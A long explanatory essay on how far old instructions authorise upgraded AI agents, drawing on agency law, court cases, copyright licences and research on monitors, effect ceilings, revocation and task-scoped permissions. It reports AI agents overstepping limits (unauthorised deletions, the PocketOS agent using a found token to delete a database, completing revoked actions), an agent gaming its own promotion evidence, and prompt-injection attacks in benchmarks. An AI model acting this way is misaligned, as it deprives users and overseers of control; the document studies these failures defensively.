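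The agents checked the discount note in 20.1% of episodes in the main run and 23.1% in a repeat, less often than the one third expected if they had picked two notes at random. When the note contained no prohibition, they checked it in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes, respectively. They still followed the prohibition after it was withdrawn in 77.3% of episodes in the main run, and in 74.7% both in the repeat and in a different scenario about choosing a supplier.

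The agents almost always followed the correction once they saw it. In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to check the discount note followed the current record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't check it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to retrieve that note's source, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This required knowing which note was out of date, so the result shows how much a better choice of checks could achieve, but not how a real agent could choose which notes to check.

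A more practical remedy was to add one sentence telling agents to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a scenario where the outdated limit blocked the most tempting action, this raised the share of decisions in line with the current record by 89.3 percentage points. Showing the date of each note's latest source record did not clearly change which notes the agents checked. Allowing more checks also helped; in one version, agents looked up the outdated limit 17.0% of the time with two checks and 88.7% with four.

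The outdated notes in this study made agents too cautious, whereas an outdated permission would make them too bold. Agents might check permissions more often, because Nakayashiki had previously found that they tend to check notes that support a plan they already favour, and permissions often support such plans. But the sentence that worked so well in this study would direct an agent's few checks towards limits, and could leave an old permission unchecked.

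## What an old instruction authorises

An agent that checks an old permission still has to decide what it covers. Even if the record is genuine, accurate and still in force, its author may have written it for a much weaker agent. The user of the email assistant said "Keep my inbox tidy" and has never withdrawn the instruction. Whether it now lets the assistant delete mail or close accounts depends on how it should be interpreted. Lawyers face this problem with contracts, statutes and licences.

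### Four readings of "Keep my inbox tidy"

The simplest approach is to look only at the words. An empty inbox is tidy, so a literal reading lets the assistant delete every message, which would be disastrous. The same reading would not let it close an account with a shop that sends five adverts a day, even if that would be convenient, because the account is not part of the inbox.

The assistant could instead go by what the user expected when she wrote the instruction. It could only label messages then, so she expected labels. This reading is safe and predictable, but it never lets the assistant do anything new. It would rule out binning a two-year-old newsletter, even though few people would mind that. What the reading allows also depends on how one describes her expectation. Archiving old mail goes too far if she expected coloured labels, but is fine if she expected only that nothing would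 go missing.

A third approach is to consider her purpose. Moving newsletters out of the way helps if she wanted to find important messages quickly, and unsubscribing helps if she wanted less mail. But the more generally one states a purpose, the more it permits. "Spend less time on email" could cover answering her colleagues for her. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system will often push to an extreme whatever its objective leaves out. "Tidy" leaves out the value of old messages, so an agent that pursues only tidiness has no reason to keep any.

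Finally, the assistant could consider what the user would want now if she knew what it knows. This reading accounts best for changes in her circumstances. If she is now in a legal dispute and needs her old correspondence, she doesn't want it deleted, whatever she had in mind two years ago. But the assistant has to guess her wishes, and it could defend almost any action by claiming that she would have approved.

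The table gives a plausible answer under each reading.

| Action | Literal words | Expectation at the time | Purpose | Present wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a receipt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move an old newsletter to the bin | Yes | No | Probably | Probably, while she can still recover it |
| Permanently delete ten years of mail | Yes | No | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Unsubscribe from a mailing list | Unclear | No | Yes, if she wanted less mail | Depends on the list |
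| Reply to a colleague | Unclear | No | Only if she wanted to save time | Unlikely, unless she sees the reply first |
| Close a shop account | No | No | Only if she wanted less mail | Unlikely |

### What the law of agency says about scope

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and company directors. The standard summary of the American rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, so software doesn't easily fit (the main sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using agency law as a guide for training AI agents, without proposing to make them legal persons. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that such work relies heavily on the common law, the tradition of England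 and the United States, and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. The rules are still useful here because courts developed them from many disputes about delegation.

Lawyers use "authority" for what the principal has agreed to, which can be much less than what the software permits. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. In Open Casebook's example, a mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission for each turn of the wrench, but the request doesn't authorise opening a laboratory to develop new brakes.

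This rule combines three of the four readings. It starts from the principal's words and conduct, takes account of her objectives, and applies both at the moment of action. Her original expectation is evidence of what she meant, but it doesn't set a permanent limit. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a duty to interpret instructions "in light of the principal's present wishes". As the Restatement's Reporter, DeMott was responsible for drafting it.

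The agent's understanding of what the principal wants has to be reasonable and has to rest on something the principal said or did. The agent can't substitute its own idea of what would be good for the principal. DeMott calls an agent an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who may have to decide what is in someone's best interests. An unused shop account may well be a security risk, which is a good reason for the assistant to suggest closing it but doesn't authorise the assistant to close it.

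Kolt applies these rules to a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to use discretion. Kolt argues that such authority is less a fixed mandate than a continuing process of interpretation, and that the agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Rules such as "do nothing illegal" help, but they don't settle most of the doubtful choices, which are legal. *Governing AI Agents* also quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that someone with a delegated power is allowed to use it for a narrower range of purposes than they are able to.

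Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether AI agents respect that difference. (This is a different team from the one that studied saved approvals.) In their opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes a few promotions itself. She loses nothing important, but she had only asked for suggestions. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In each task, the agent was technically able to take the unauthorised action but could finish without it.

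In one experiment, agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, harness and effort setting. In matched pairs of tasks, it was 17.9% when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. More reasoning made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The tasks deliberately put agents under the kinds of pressure that had led to trouble before, so everyday rates may be lower. The experiment didn't compare old instructions with new ones, but it suggests that agents can't yet reliably infer the limits of an instruction from its wording.

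### When authority lapses

An agent's authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's current Restatement of Agency, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that "the principal no longer would assent". The previous Restatement, from 1958, dealt separately with changes in the value of property.

Suppose an owner authorises an agent to sell some land for £100,000. Before finding a buyer, the agent learns that a survey has found lithium under the land, raising its value to £2 million. The owner hasn't heard the news and hasn't changed the instruction. The agent should still realise that the owner wouldn't agree to sell for a twentieth of the land's value, so the agent no longer has authority to sell at that price. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a similar example in which a principal asks an agent to buy silver and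 the price doubles overnight. It describes the authority as terminated or suspended. Suspension seems the better description where the principal might still want the deal, since the agent can resume once the principal confirms.

The rule depends on what the agent knows. An agent who couldn't have heard about the lithium would still have authority to sell at the old price, because the agent could still reasonably believe that the owner wanted the sale. An AI agent may not know about a change even when the change is in the agent itself. If its memory contains an undated note about keeping the inbox tidy, it can't tell that the user wrote the note for an assistant that only applied labels. The Restatement lists an agent's death among the events that end authority, but not a sudden increase in the agent's abilities, presumably because that rarely happens to human agents.

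The email assistant's case differs somewhat from the land sale. The owner authorised a sale for £100,000, and the discovery made that same sale a mistake. Labelling messages is still harmless, so the assistant keeps its authority to do that. Its new actions raise a question of scope under section 2.02, because the user may never have authorised them. The saved approval for "python3 runner.py" is closer to the land sale, because rewriting the file can make the approved command itself harmful.

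Reading an instruction narrowly after the agent has acted may also fail to protect the principal. In the law governing human agents, an outsider can hold a principal to a deal if the principal's own conduct led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. DeMott notes that a principal's earlier consent can bind them to transactions they would now prefer to avoid. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a user might have to honour a supplier's quotation that her assistant had accepted from her email address, even though her instruction to "tidy" didn't cover it.

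### The babysitter and the amusement park

American courts face a related problem when officials claim new powers under old statutes. Congress often gives the president or an agency broad powers in general terms. Decades later, an official may decide that those terms allow something far larger than anyone has attempted. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to grant powers of great economic and political significance clearly, and are reluctant to find them in vague or minor wording.

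The Supreme Court ruled on one such dispute in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A statute let the education secretary "waive or modify" rules on student aid during a national emergency, and the secretary relied on it to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The court held that the statute did not authorise the cancellation.

Justice Barrett agreed and, in a separate opinion, compared the doctrine to everyday delegation. In her example, a parent leaves her young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett accepted that the trip may fit the literal words, but argued that a reasonable babysitter would understand the instruction to cover an ice cream or a film. She argued that a parent who meant to allow something so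 large would have been more explicit.

Barrett supports this with section 2.02 of the Restatement and a second example. A grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock tells a clerk to buy apples for the store. The clerk has no authority to buy 1,000. The quantity alone takes the purchase outside the instruction, since the grocer did ask for apples. By the same logic, a user might be happy for an assistant to bin one old newsletter but not 40,000 messages in an afternoon.

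Context can also widen an instruction. Barrett would be more inclined to see the trip as authorised if the parent had left amusement park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where to find the suitcases or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. It would also matter if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before, or was their grandparent.

The credit card in this story is like the email assistant's token. It lets the babysitter pay for the hotel, but it doesn't show that the parent agreed to a hotel stay. The assistant's case for acting is weaker than the babysitter's in one respect. Any babysitter with a car could have driven to the park, so the parent had some reason to rule that out. The email user had no reason to forbid deletions by an assistant that couldn't delete anything, so her silence is even weaker evidence of what she would accept.

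### The 2026 tariff case

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. A 1977 statute lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute authorised no tariffs.

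Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, pointed out that Congress had used explicit terms and strict limits when it delegated tariff powers in other statutes. No president had used this statute to impose a tariff in nearly half a century, and the sums at stake were far greater than in the court's earlier cases. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary interpretation and considered the doctrine unnecessary. The dissenters mostly accepted the doctrine but thought this statute was clear enough to satisfy it. The case therefore supports reading old, general wording cautiously more than it supports a special rule about vast powers.

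The historical part of Roberts's argument doesn't apply as easily to AI agents. Earlier presidents could have tried to impose tariffs under the statute, and none did, which suggests they didn't think it gave them the power. The email assistant deleted nothing in its first two years because it had no tool for deleting. That record shows what the user was used to, but it doesn't show whether she would have allowed deletion. If the assistant had been able to delete mail throughout and never had, its restraint would be better evidence of how both of them understood the instruction.

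Gorsuch wrote separately to argue that courts had long treated private agents with similar suspicion. In 1827 an English court held that a principal who had authorised an agent to act "generally for him and in his name" had not allowed the agent to accept debts on his behalf. In 1841 another English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow on its owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. An American court ruled in 1870 that permission to sell casks of whiskey did not include permission to guarantee buyers against seizure of the casks. The mine manager resembles the PocketOS coding agent, which treated a login problem as a reason to go far outside its task.

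Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about why such cases are decided as they are. Gorsuch points out that children do have fun on rollercoasters, so the ordinary meaning of the words can't exclude the trip. In his view, a separate rule excludes it, because someone using delegated power needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. If one parent had said the same words when leaving the children with the other, the trip would have caused no difficulty. Barrett replies that the relationship between the speakers is part of the context that gives the words their meaning. She also objects that judges have no clear right to impose a rule that narrows a statute's fair meaning.

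That objection has little force for AI agents. A developer, or the principal herself, can require an agent to have explicit permission for extraordinary actions, and nobody's constitutional powers are at stake. Such a rule would sometimes stop an agent from doing what the user meant, but it would be a known precaution that the user could switch off.

### How instructions differ from statutes

A court can't ask the Congress of 1977 what it meant, so a judge who finds two readings almost equally convincing has to choose one. An agent can usually ask its principal, though each question uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. Being able to ask changes what counts as a good interpretation. An assistant torn between two readings can label the messages and ask the user about the rest.

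Principals can also correct a mistake more easily than Congress can. Gorsuch explains that a private principal can withdraw authority from an agent who oversteps. But if a court reads a statute too broadly, Congress must pass a new law to take the power back, and the president who holds that power can veto the law. A broad reading of an instruction is therefore less dangerous than a broad reading of a statute, as long as the agent's actions are small or reversible, because withdrawing authority doesn't undo past actions such as permanently deleting mail.

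*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment from the Restatement that the principal's right of control assumes the principal can assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. If an assistant acts overnight, or faster than anyone can follow, the user may still have the right of control but no chance to use it.

It would also be odd to examine the email user's choice of "tidy" as closely as judges examined "regulate". Legislators have professional drafters and expect their words to last for decades, whereas she typed four words, perhaps on her phone, to a program that could label messages.

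### Old copyright licences and new media

Copyright licences raise a similar problem, because their terms can stay the same while technology multiplies what the holder could do with them. Film companies and publishers have repeatedly claimed that an old licence covered a medium that barely existed when the parties signed the licence. American courts have ruled both for and against them.

*Cohen v. Paramount* (1988) concerned a song licensed in 1969 for use in a film. The licence allowed the film's owner to show it in cinemas and on television, and reserved all other rights to the song's owner. Paramount later sold the film on videocassette, and a federal appeals court held that the licence didn't cover those sales. The court reasoned that the parties didn't know of home video recorders in 1969, and that a cassette gave viewers much more control over the film than a broadcast did.

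A different appeals court reached the opposite result in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998). In 1939 Igor Stravinsky had licensed Disney, for $6,000, to use *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia* and to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for the film. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and took in hundreds of millions of dollars. The court held that the words were broad enough to include video, and that someone who wants an exception to the reasonable meaning of a contract should negotiate for it. The court also had evidence that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939.

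Random House held licences to print and sell novels by Kurt Vonnegut and others "in book form". The novelists then sold the electronic rights to a new company, Rosetta Books, and Random House asked a court to stop it from selling the ebooks. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001), the judge refused, finding that "in book form" probably didn't include ebooks. An appeals court upheld that decision the following year. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't finally settle what the contracts meant.

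Differences in wording explain much of the disagreement. "Any manner, medium or form" suggests that the parties expected change, while "in book form" describes one kind of product. But the courts in *Cohen* and *Boosey* also disagreed about who should bear the risk when a contract doesn't mention a use. In *Cohen* the song's owner kept any rights that nobody had mentioned, whereas in *Boosey* the composer would have had to ask for a limit.

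The reasons for favouring the licence holder are weak when the holder is an AI agent. Disney had paid for its rights and was free to pursue its own interests, so it could fairly expect to keep the rights that the licence's wording covered. An agent is supposed to act for its principal. Kolt cites an article in which DeMott writes that an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or anyone other than the principal. The email assistant has paid nothing for the right to delete mail and loses nothing if it has to wait. The company that makes it might benefit if it does more, but that is hardly a reason to read the user's words more broadly.

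### The argument for fresh authority

The agency rules, the babysitter and the licences suggest an argument about old instructions:

1. An instruction authorises what a reasonable agent would take its author to have meant.
2. Authors rely on an agent's known limits instead of writing every limit down.
3. When those limits vanish, the words alone do not show that the author agrees to drastic new actions.
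4. The agent therefore needs fresh authority before it takes such actions.

A drastic action here is one that is costly, hard to undo or likely to commit the author to other people.

One objection is that people sometimes word instructions broadly on purpose. Kolt notes that a principal may leave an instruction vague because the agent will be better placed to decide, or because nobody could list every situation in advance. A user who writes "Deal with my email however you think best" has chosen to trust the agent's judgement, and restricting it to labelling messages would ignore what she meant.

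This is consistent with the argument, because a reasonable agent would see that she meant to give it wide discretion. It is harder to say how far that discretion extends. The principal in the 1827 case used wording at least as broad and still hadn't agreed to take on debts. Someone who lets an agent choose how to handle her email doesn't necessarily authorise it to decide how much she could lose.

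Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's text covers principals who consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent taking a commission from the other side. The consent must concern either a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Agency law doesn't apply this test to every instruction, but the test shows how a permission can be broad without being unlimited. For example, "Delete any newsletter I haven't opened for a year" covers thousands of future deletions, all of which its author can foresee.

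Developers' system prompts seldom forbid things the model can't do, which is good evidence for the claim that authors rely on known limits. Kolt also cites a comment in the Restatement that an agent's duty of loyalty saves the principal from having to add explicit prohibitions. Many ordinary users, though, don't know what their assistant can or can't do, so they can't be relying on its limits. For these users, the claim should instead be that they never considered the drastic action, and so neither allowed nor forbade it. The rest of the argument still holds, because people don't agree to an action by failing to think of it.

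Other users know about a limit and resent it. If someone has complained every week that her assistant can't delete old newsletters, she wasn't relying on that limit. Her complaints are good evidence that she would welcome a new tool that lets the assistant delete them. An agent that treated every old limit as a deliberate safeguard would get her wishes wrong.

Whether words alone show agreement to drastic actions depends partly on how people speak. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the babysitter example rests on the empirical claim that people don't give others high-stakes powers without saying so clearly. Gorsuch complains that Barrett offered no evidence of what people expect. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) put the example to ordinary Americans and reported that most did not think the amusement park trip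 broke the parent's instruction.

That finding counts against Barrett's account of what the words mean. It weakens the argument about agents less, because an action can be consistent with an instruction even if the person who gave the instruction never agreed to the action. A parent might concede that the trip counted as fun and still be furious about the hotel bill. But the finding means that an agent's developer can't assume users share a clear sense of an instruction's limits.

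People also upgrade their agents because they want them to do more. A user who pays for a better assistant would be annoyed if it still only labelled messages, and the upgrade might seem to show that she agrees to it doing more. How much it shows depends on who made the change and what they knew. In the inbox example, the developer upgraded the agent, and the user may not have noticed. Kolt observes that people usually have limited information about an agent's abilities before they use it, so even someone who chose the upgrade may not know what she has agreed to.

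If she chose a version whose description said that it closes unused shopping accounts, her choice is like leaving the tickets on the counter. Paying for one described only as "more capable" is closer to mentioning a budget. It suggests that she wants more done, but not what. A new tool is usually clearer evidence than a new model, because a tool has a particular use. The shop that gave its customer-service agent a refund tool obviously meant the agent to pay some refunds, but didn't agree to let it rewrite the returns policy.

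The last objection is that narrow readings would block useful work. *Cohen* shows the danger, since a film with dozens of licensed songs might never reach a new medium if its owner had to find and pay every composer or heir. An assistant that needed new permission for every improvement would be just as frustrating. The argument avoids most of this problem because it applies only to drastic actions. Without asking again, the assistant could sort mail more accurately or archive newsletters that the user can easily retrieve, because these actions serve her purpose and she can reverse any she dislikes.

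The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises justify. The words alone don't show agreement, but a user can show it in other ways. If she has approved the same kind of deletion every month for a year, the agent has more evidence of agreement than four old words provide. "Fresh authority" should therefore include clear evidence from her later conduct, as well as a new answer to a new question. Whether the evidence is clear enough will often be debatable, and the argument doesn't include an exact boundary between ordinary and drastic actions.

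The same reasoning does not release an agent from old limits. A user may have written "Ask me before deleting anything" because an early model kept deleting the wrong messages. If the new model rarely does, she may no longer insist on being asked, but under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Wrongly dropping the limit could also lose her messages she can't get back, while wrongly keeping it only leads to some unnecessary questions, and she can lift it whenever she likes. An assistant that thinks the rule is out of date can tell her so and let her decide.

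## Which changes should end or suspend a grant

The email user could avoid much of this interpretation by saying in advance what her instruction covers, how long it lasts and which upgrades it should survive. Developers can build the same limits into software, so an outdated grant stops working even if she has forgotten about it.

### Zhang and Zhang's model

Zhang and Zhang argue that people often confuse three questions when an agent changes: whether the old grant survives, how much of it should be active now if it does, and what the agent can never do under that grant, whatever happens later.

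The model divides a grant into three parts. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change through which the grant may continue. The active authority is what the agent may currently do. The effect ceiling, B, is the limit on what the grant can ever allow, and only a new grant from the principal can raise it. The principal sets the envelope and the ceiling when making the grant, and chooses a starting authority within the ceiling.

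Suppose a programmer sets a ceiling of four actions for a coding agent: reading the project's files, running tests, editing code and saving changes to a test copy. At first, the agent may only read files and run tests. Under the envelope, the agent may gain new memories and tools, but nobody may replace its model with another company's.

A week later, the harness proposes that the agent should be able to read, test, edit and publish. A monitor, which is a program outside the agent's control that checks each action, works out the overlap:

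active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Publishing isn't in B, so the agent may now read, test and edit. Because editing is an expansion, the agent must also meet a condition that the programmer set in advance, such as completing 20 tasks that pass the programmer's own tests. Giving up authority needs no condition, but swapping one permission for another counts as an expansion, so it does need one.

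If the developer then switches to another company's model, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next controlled action, even if that action is only running a test. The programmer didn't approve the new model, even if it uses the same tools in the same way. Switching back doesn't restore the grant, because the monitor checks every change since the grant began.

The envelope and the ceiling catch different problems. The envelope allows a new publishing tool, so the grant continues, but the ceiling prevents the agent from using the tool. The grant stops when the new model arrives, because the envelope forbids that change, even though every proposed action is within the ceiling. An envelope can refer to any of the six classes of change, including a move to a new phase of the task.

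### Why changes can't carry an agent past the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, everything the agent does to the outside world stays within a ceiling that the user issued, however often the agent changes. The proof is a chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

what an action does ⊆ what it requests ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The monitor allows an action only if the whole request fits within the active authority, and the active authority fits within the ceiling because the monitor removes anything outside it. If every action stays within a ceiling, so does any series of them. The theorem needs four assumptions:

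1. Every effect that the system is supposed to control passes through the monitor.
2. The request, as the monitor reads it, covers everything the action will really do.
3. Active authority stays within a ceiling that the user issued, including any authority the agent passes to other agents.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Each assumption can fail in practice. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and used it to send a request straight to the hosting company. A monitor that checked only the agent's listed tools would have missed that request, so the theorem would have offered no protection.

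Zhang and Zhang give an example of a monitor that fails only because its information about the agent is outdated. A harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then asks to run a test, which its grant allows, but the test now sends its results to an outside server. The monitor will make the same mistake every time the test runs, even though it applies its rule correctly.

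The proof is simple because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Its main use is to show engineers what they have to build, and that care elsewhere can't make up for a monitor that fails to detect what the agent is able to do.

Even with a perfect monitor, the theorem doesn't show that an action serves the principal's intent. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit code can still edit it badly. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks, because two actions that each stay within a ceiling can together reveal a secret. Its usefulness depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling allows anything, the theorem is true but useless, and if the ceiling is very low, the agent keeps stopping. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling.

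They identify combinations of permitted changes as the main open problem. The permitted changes might include new software packages and edits to configuration files that are harmless separately but together open a connection to the internet. A monitor that only checks each change against a list of permitted ones would allow both, so it also has to estimate what the agent can do after the changes.

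### Stopping work that has already begun

A grant may need to shrink even when the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption can make those tests irrelevant without changing the agent's model, tools or credentials. Shajari's system would then lower the agent's trading limits, or let it only recommend trades, until new evidence justified restoring its authority, which could never exceed the ceiling set by the principal.

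Lowering a limit doesn't stop an order that the system has already approved and queued. Shajari therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the limit falls before the order goes out, the last checkpoint rejects the order because version 42 now applies. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, so the results show the mechanism can work in one kind of system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) extends the point to work that an agent has handed to others. Whoever ends the grant must let that work finish, block it or attach it to a grant that is still valid.

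Agents often carry on if nobody tells them that their authority has changed. In an experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent using a GPT model completed an action it was no longer authorised to take in 25 of 36 runs. When the agent had a tool for checking the current status, it used the tool after the change in 34 runs, and unauthorised completions fell to 2 of 36. This suggests that most of the earlier failures happened because the agent had no information about the change. Two failures would still be too many for payments, so software should also check the status just before the action takes effect.

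Principals also need a way to end grants themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission they had already given. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this.

### Earned autonomy

Many people would let an agent earn more freedom through good work, as employers do with new staff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks in which mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. An agent could qualify for these with a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, the paper proposes permissions that adapt to the risk.

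Under this approach, the agent makes its early mistakes while it can do little damage, and the principal has to answer fewer questions as the record improves. The record can also be strong evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant moves 300 newsletters to the bin, and the user checks them all and finds no mistakes. If the assistant got one in a hundred wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its error rate is probably below 1%.

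But 300 newsletters are little evidence of how well the assistant would answer a colleague, or of what it would do if an attacker hid instructions in an email. And if the developer has since replaced the model, the record is of the old model's behaviour.

Zhang and Zhang propose letting an agent's performance activate more of a grant without raising the grant's ceiling. If the evidence of performance is misleading, the agent can gain authority only up to a limit the principal has already accepted. The evidence therefore doesn't have to withstand an attacker, and ordinary signals such as test results and error rates are good enough for this purpose.

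Raising an agent's limit when it performs well is dangerous because the agent often produces the evidence of its performance. Suppose the online shop lets its customer-service agent pay refunds of up to £20, then up to £50 after 100 satisfied customers, and then any amount after 100 more. The agent can satisfy customers by overpaying them, and so raise its own limit. The shop has therefore in effect authorised refunds of any amount from the first day, even though the agent can pay only £20 at first.

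Zhang and Zhang prove a general version of this result. If an agent can produce all the evidence it needs for each promotion, the only guaranteed limit on what it can eventually do is the one set at the top stage. The shop can guarantee a lower limit by making a promotion depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a manager's signature.

Good evidence also accumulates, so an agent's active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the usual exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the permissions back by accumulating more good evidence.

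A principal can still give a successful agent a new grant with a higher ceiling. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a system that studies past activity and recommends wider or narrower permissions. A person has to approve each recommendation, which then applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine, and that an unused permission might be there for a rare emergency.

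### Expiry dates and short-lived credentials

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a grant, because it works even if nobody can detect a change. If a grant lasts 90 days and the developer replaces the model on a random day during that period, the grant will outlast the change by an average of 45 days. A seven-day grant would reduce this to three and a half days, but the user would have to renew it 52 times a year instead of about four.

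Short-lived credentials give a thief little time to use a stolen one. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends issuing credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. But if the software can always request another, as the service accounts described earlier can, the underlying grant may continue for years. A short life also does little to prevent quick damage, such as the PocketOS agent's deletion of a database in nine seconds.

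AWS therefore combines these credentials with a "permission boundary", which limits the agent's permissions even if someone edits its other permissions. This is close to an effect ceiling. AWS also recommends reviewing permissions every quarter, and warns against widening them in response to an access error without first checking whether the agent should have that access. The guidance gives no figures for how much these measures help.

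In Silverlock's proposal, the credential expires no later than the task, and renewing it can't extend the task's maximum length. The system can also remove permissions during a task. For example, once an agent has read confidential accounts, it may lose the ability to contact outside addresses. Silverlock accepts that a broad rule like this will block harmless work as well as leaks.

### Permissions for one task

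Ordinary consent screens let an application make transfers without fixing the amount or the recipient, so a user can't limit the permission to "send $100 to Bob". In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built, PAuth, which authorises only the actions a particular task requires and leaves no permission in place afterwards.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase's server uses a language model to translate this request into the exact payment it should expect. Citi's server then supplies the balance in a signed record that the agent can't alter. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It won't accept $101, or $100 to anyone else, without asking the user.

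Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. When the researchers spelled out every detail of the tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. With the original wording, only 71 did. Translating each task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, depending on the model.

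Shi, He and colleagues take a less strict approach in *Progent* (2025). A language model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Other software compares the old and new lists. If a change only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. If it adds any, someone has to approve it, unless the user has chosen a setting that approves or rejects all additions.

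On a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agents completed their legitimate tasks about as often as before. In that test, every added permission was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes added permissions, so the reviewer had relatively few to consider. These figures measure protection from attackers, and an outdated grant might cause trouble in other ways.

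Progent's list has no fixed limit, because approved additions can keep widening it. An organisation can set a fixed limit by adding general rules that no task's list may override.

A permission that ends with its task can't authorise any later action, whether or not the user would want it. Zhang and colleagues, who studied saved approvals, point out that this stops people from reusing approvals, which is why they save them. This limit suits a bank transfer better than a standing instruction to sort each day's mail.

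### Permissions that end with a step

An agent can keep permissions it no longer needs, even within one task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the unnecessary permissions an agent holds at each step and adding up the counts.

Suppose a task has three steps: read a file, change a setting and send a message. If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it holds two unnecessary permissions at every step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when first needed but never loses any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the total is 0.

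The table shows the average totals for 12 simulated tasks of four to seven steps.

| When the agent gets permissions | When it loses them | Unnecessary permissions, summed over steps | Part of that total left over from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in that area of work, at the start | Never | 117.3 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, at the start | Never | 26 | 13 |
| Each one when first needed | Never | 13 | 13 |
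| Each one when needed | At the end of the step | 0 | 0 |

Choosing a narrower set of permissions greatly reduced the total but not the number of leftovers, which were removed only by ending permissions. In a separate test, a misleading message told a small model to send a second email after it had sent the one the user wanted. The model tried to do so every time. The second email went out in all nine runs where the model kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended.

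The step-by-step rule in these tests always had exact information about what each step required, so Yu and colleagues treat its results as the best that such a rule could achieve. A real system has to work out when a step has ended, and can get it wrong.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a working version for coding agents. In one task, an agent must carry a new setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and requests temporary access to the second. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the temporary access. The agent can't end or extend a permission by claiming to have finished, because PORTICO relies on events it can check, such as the result of a test it ran itself.

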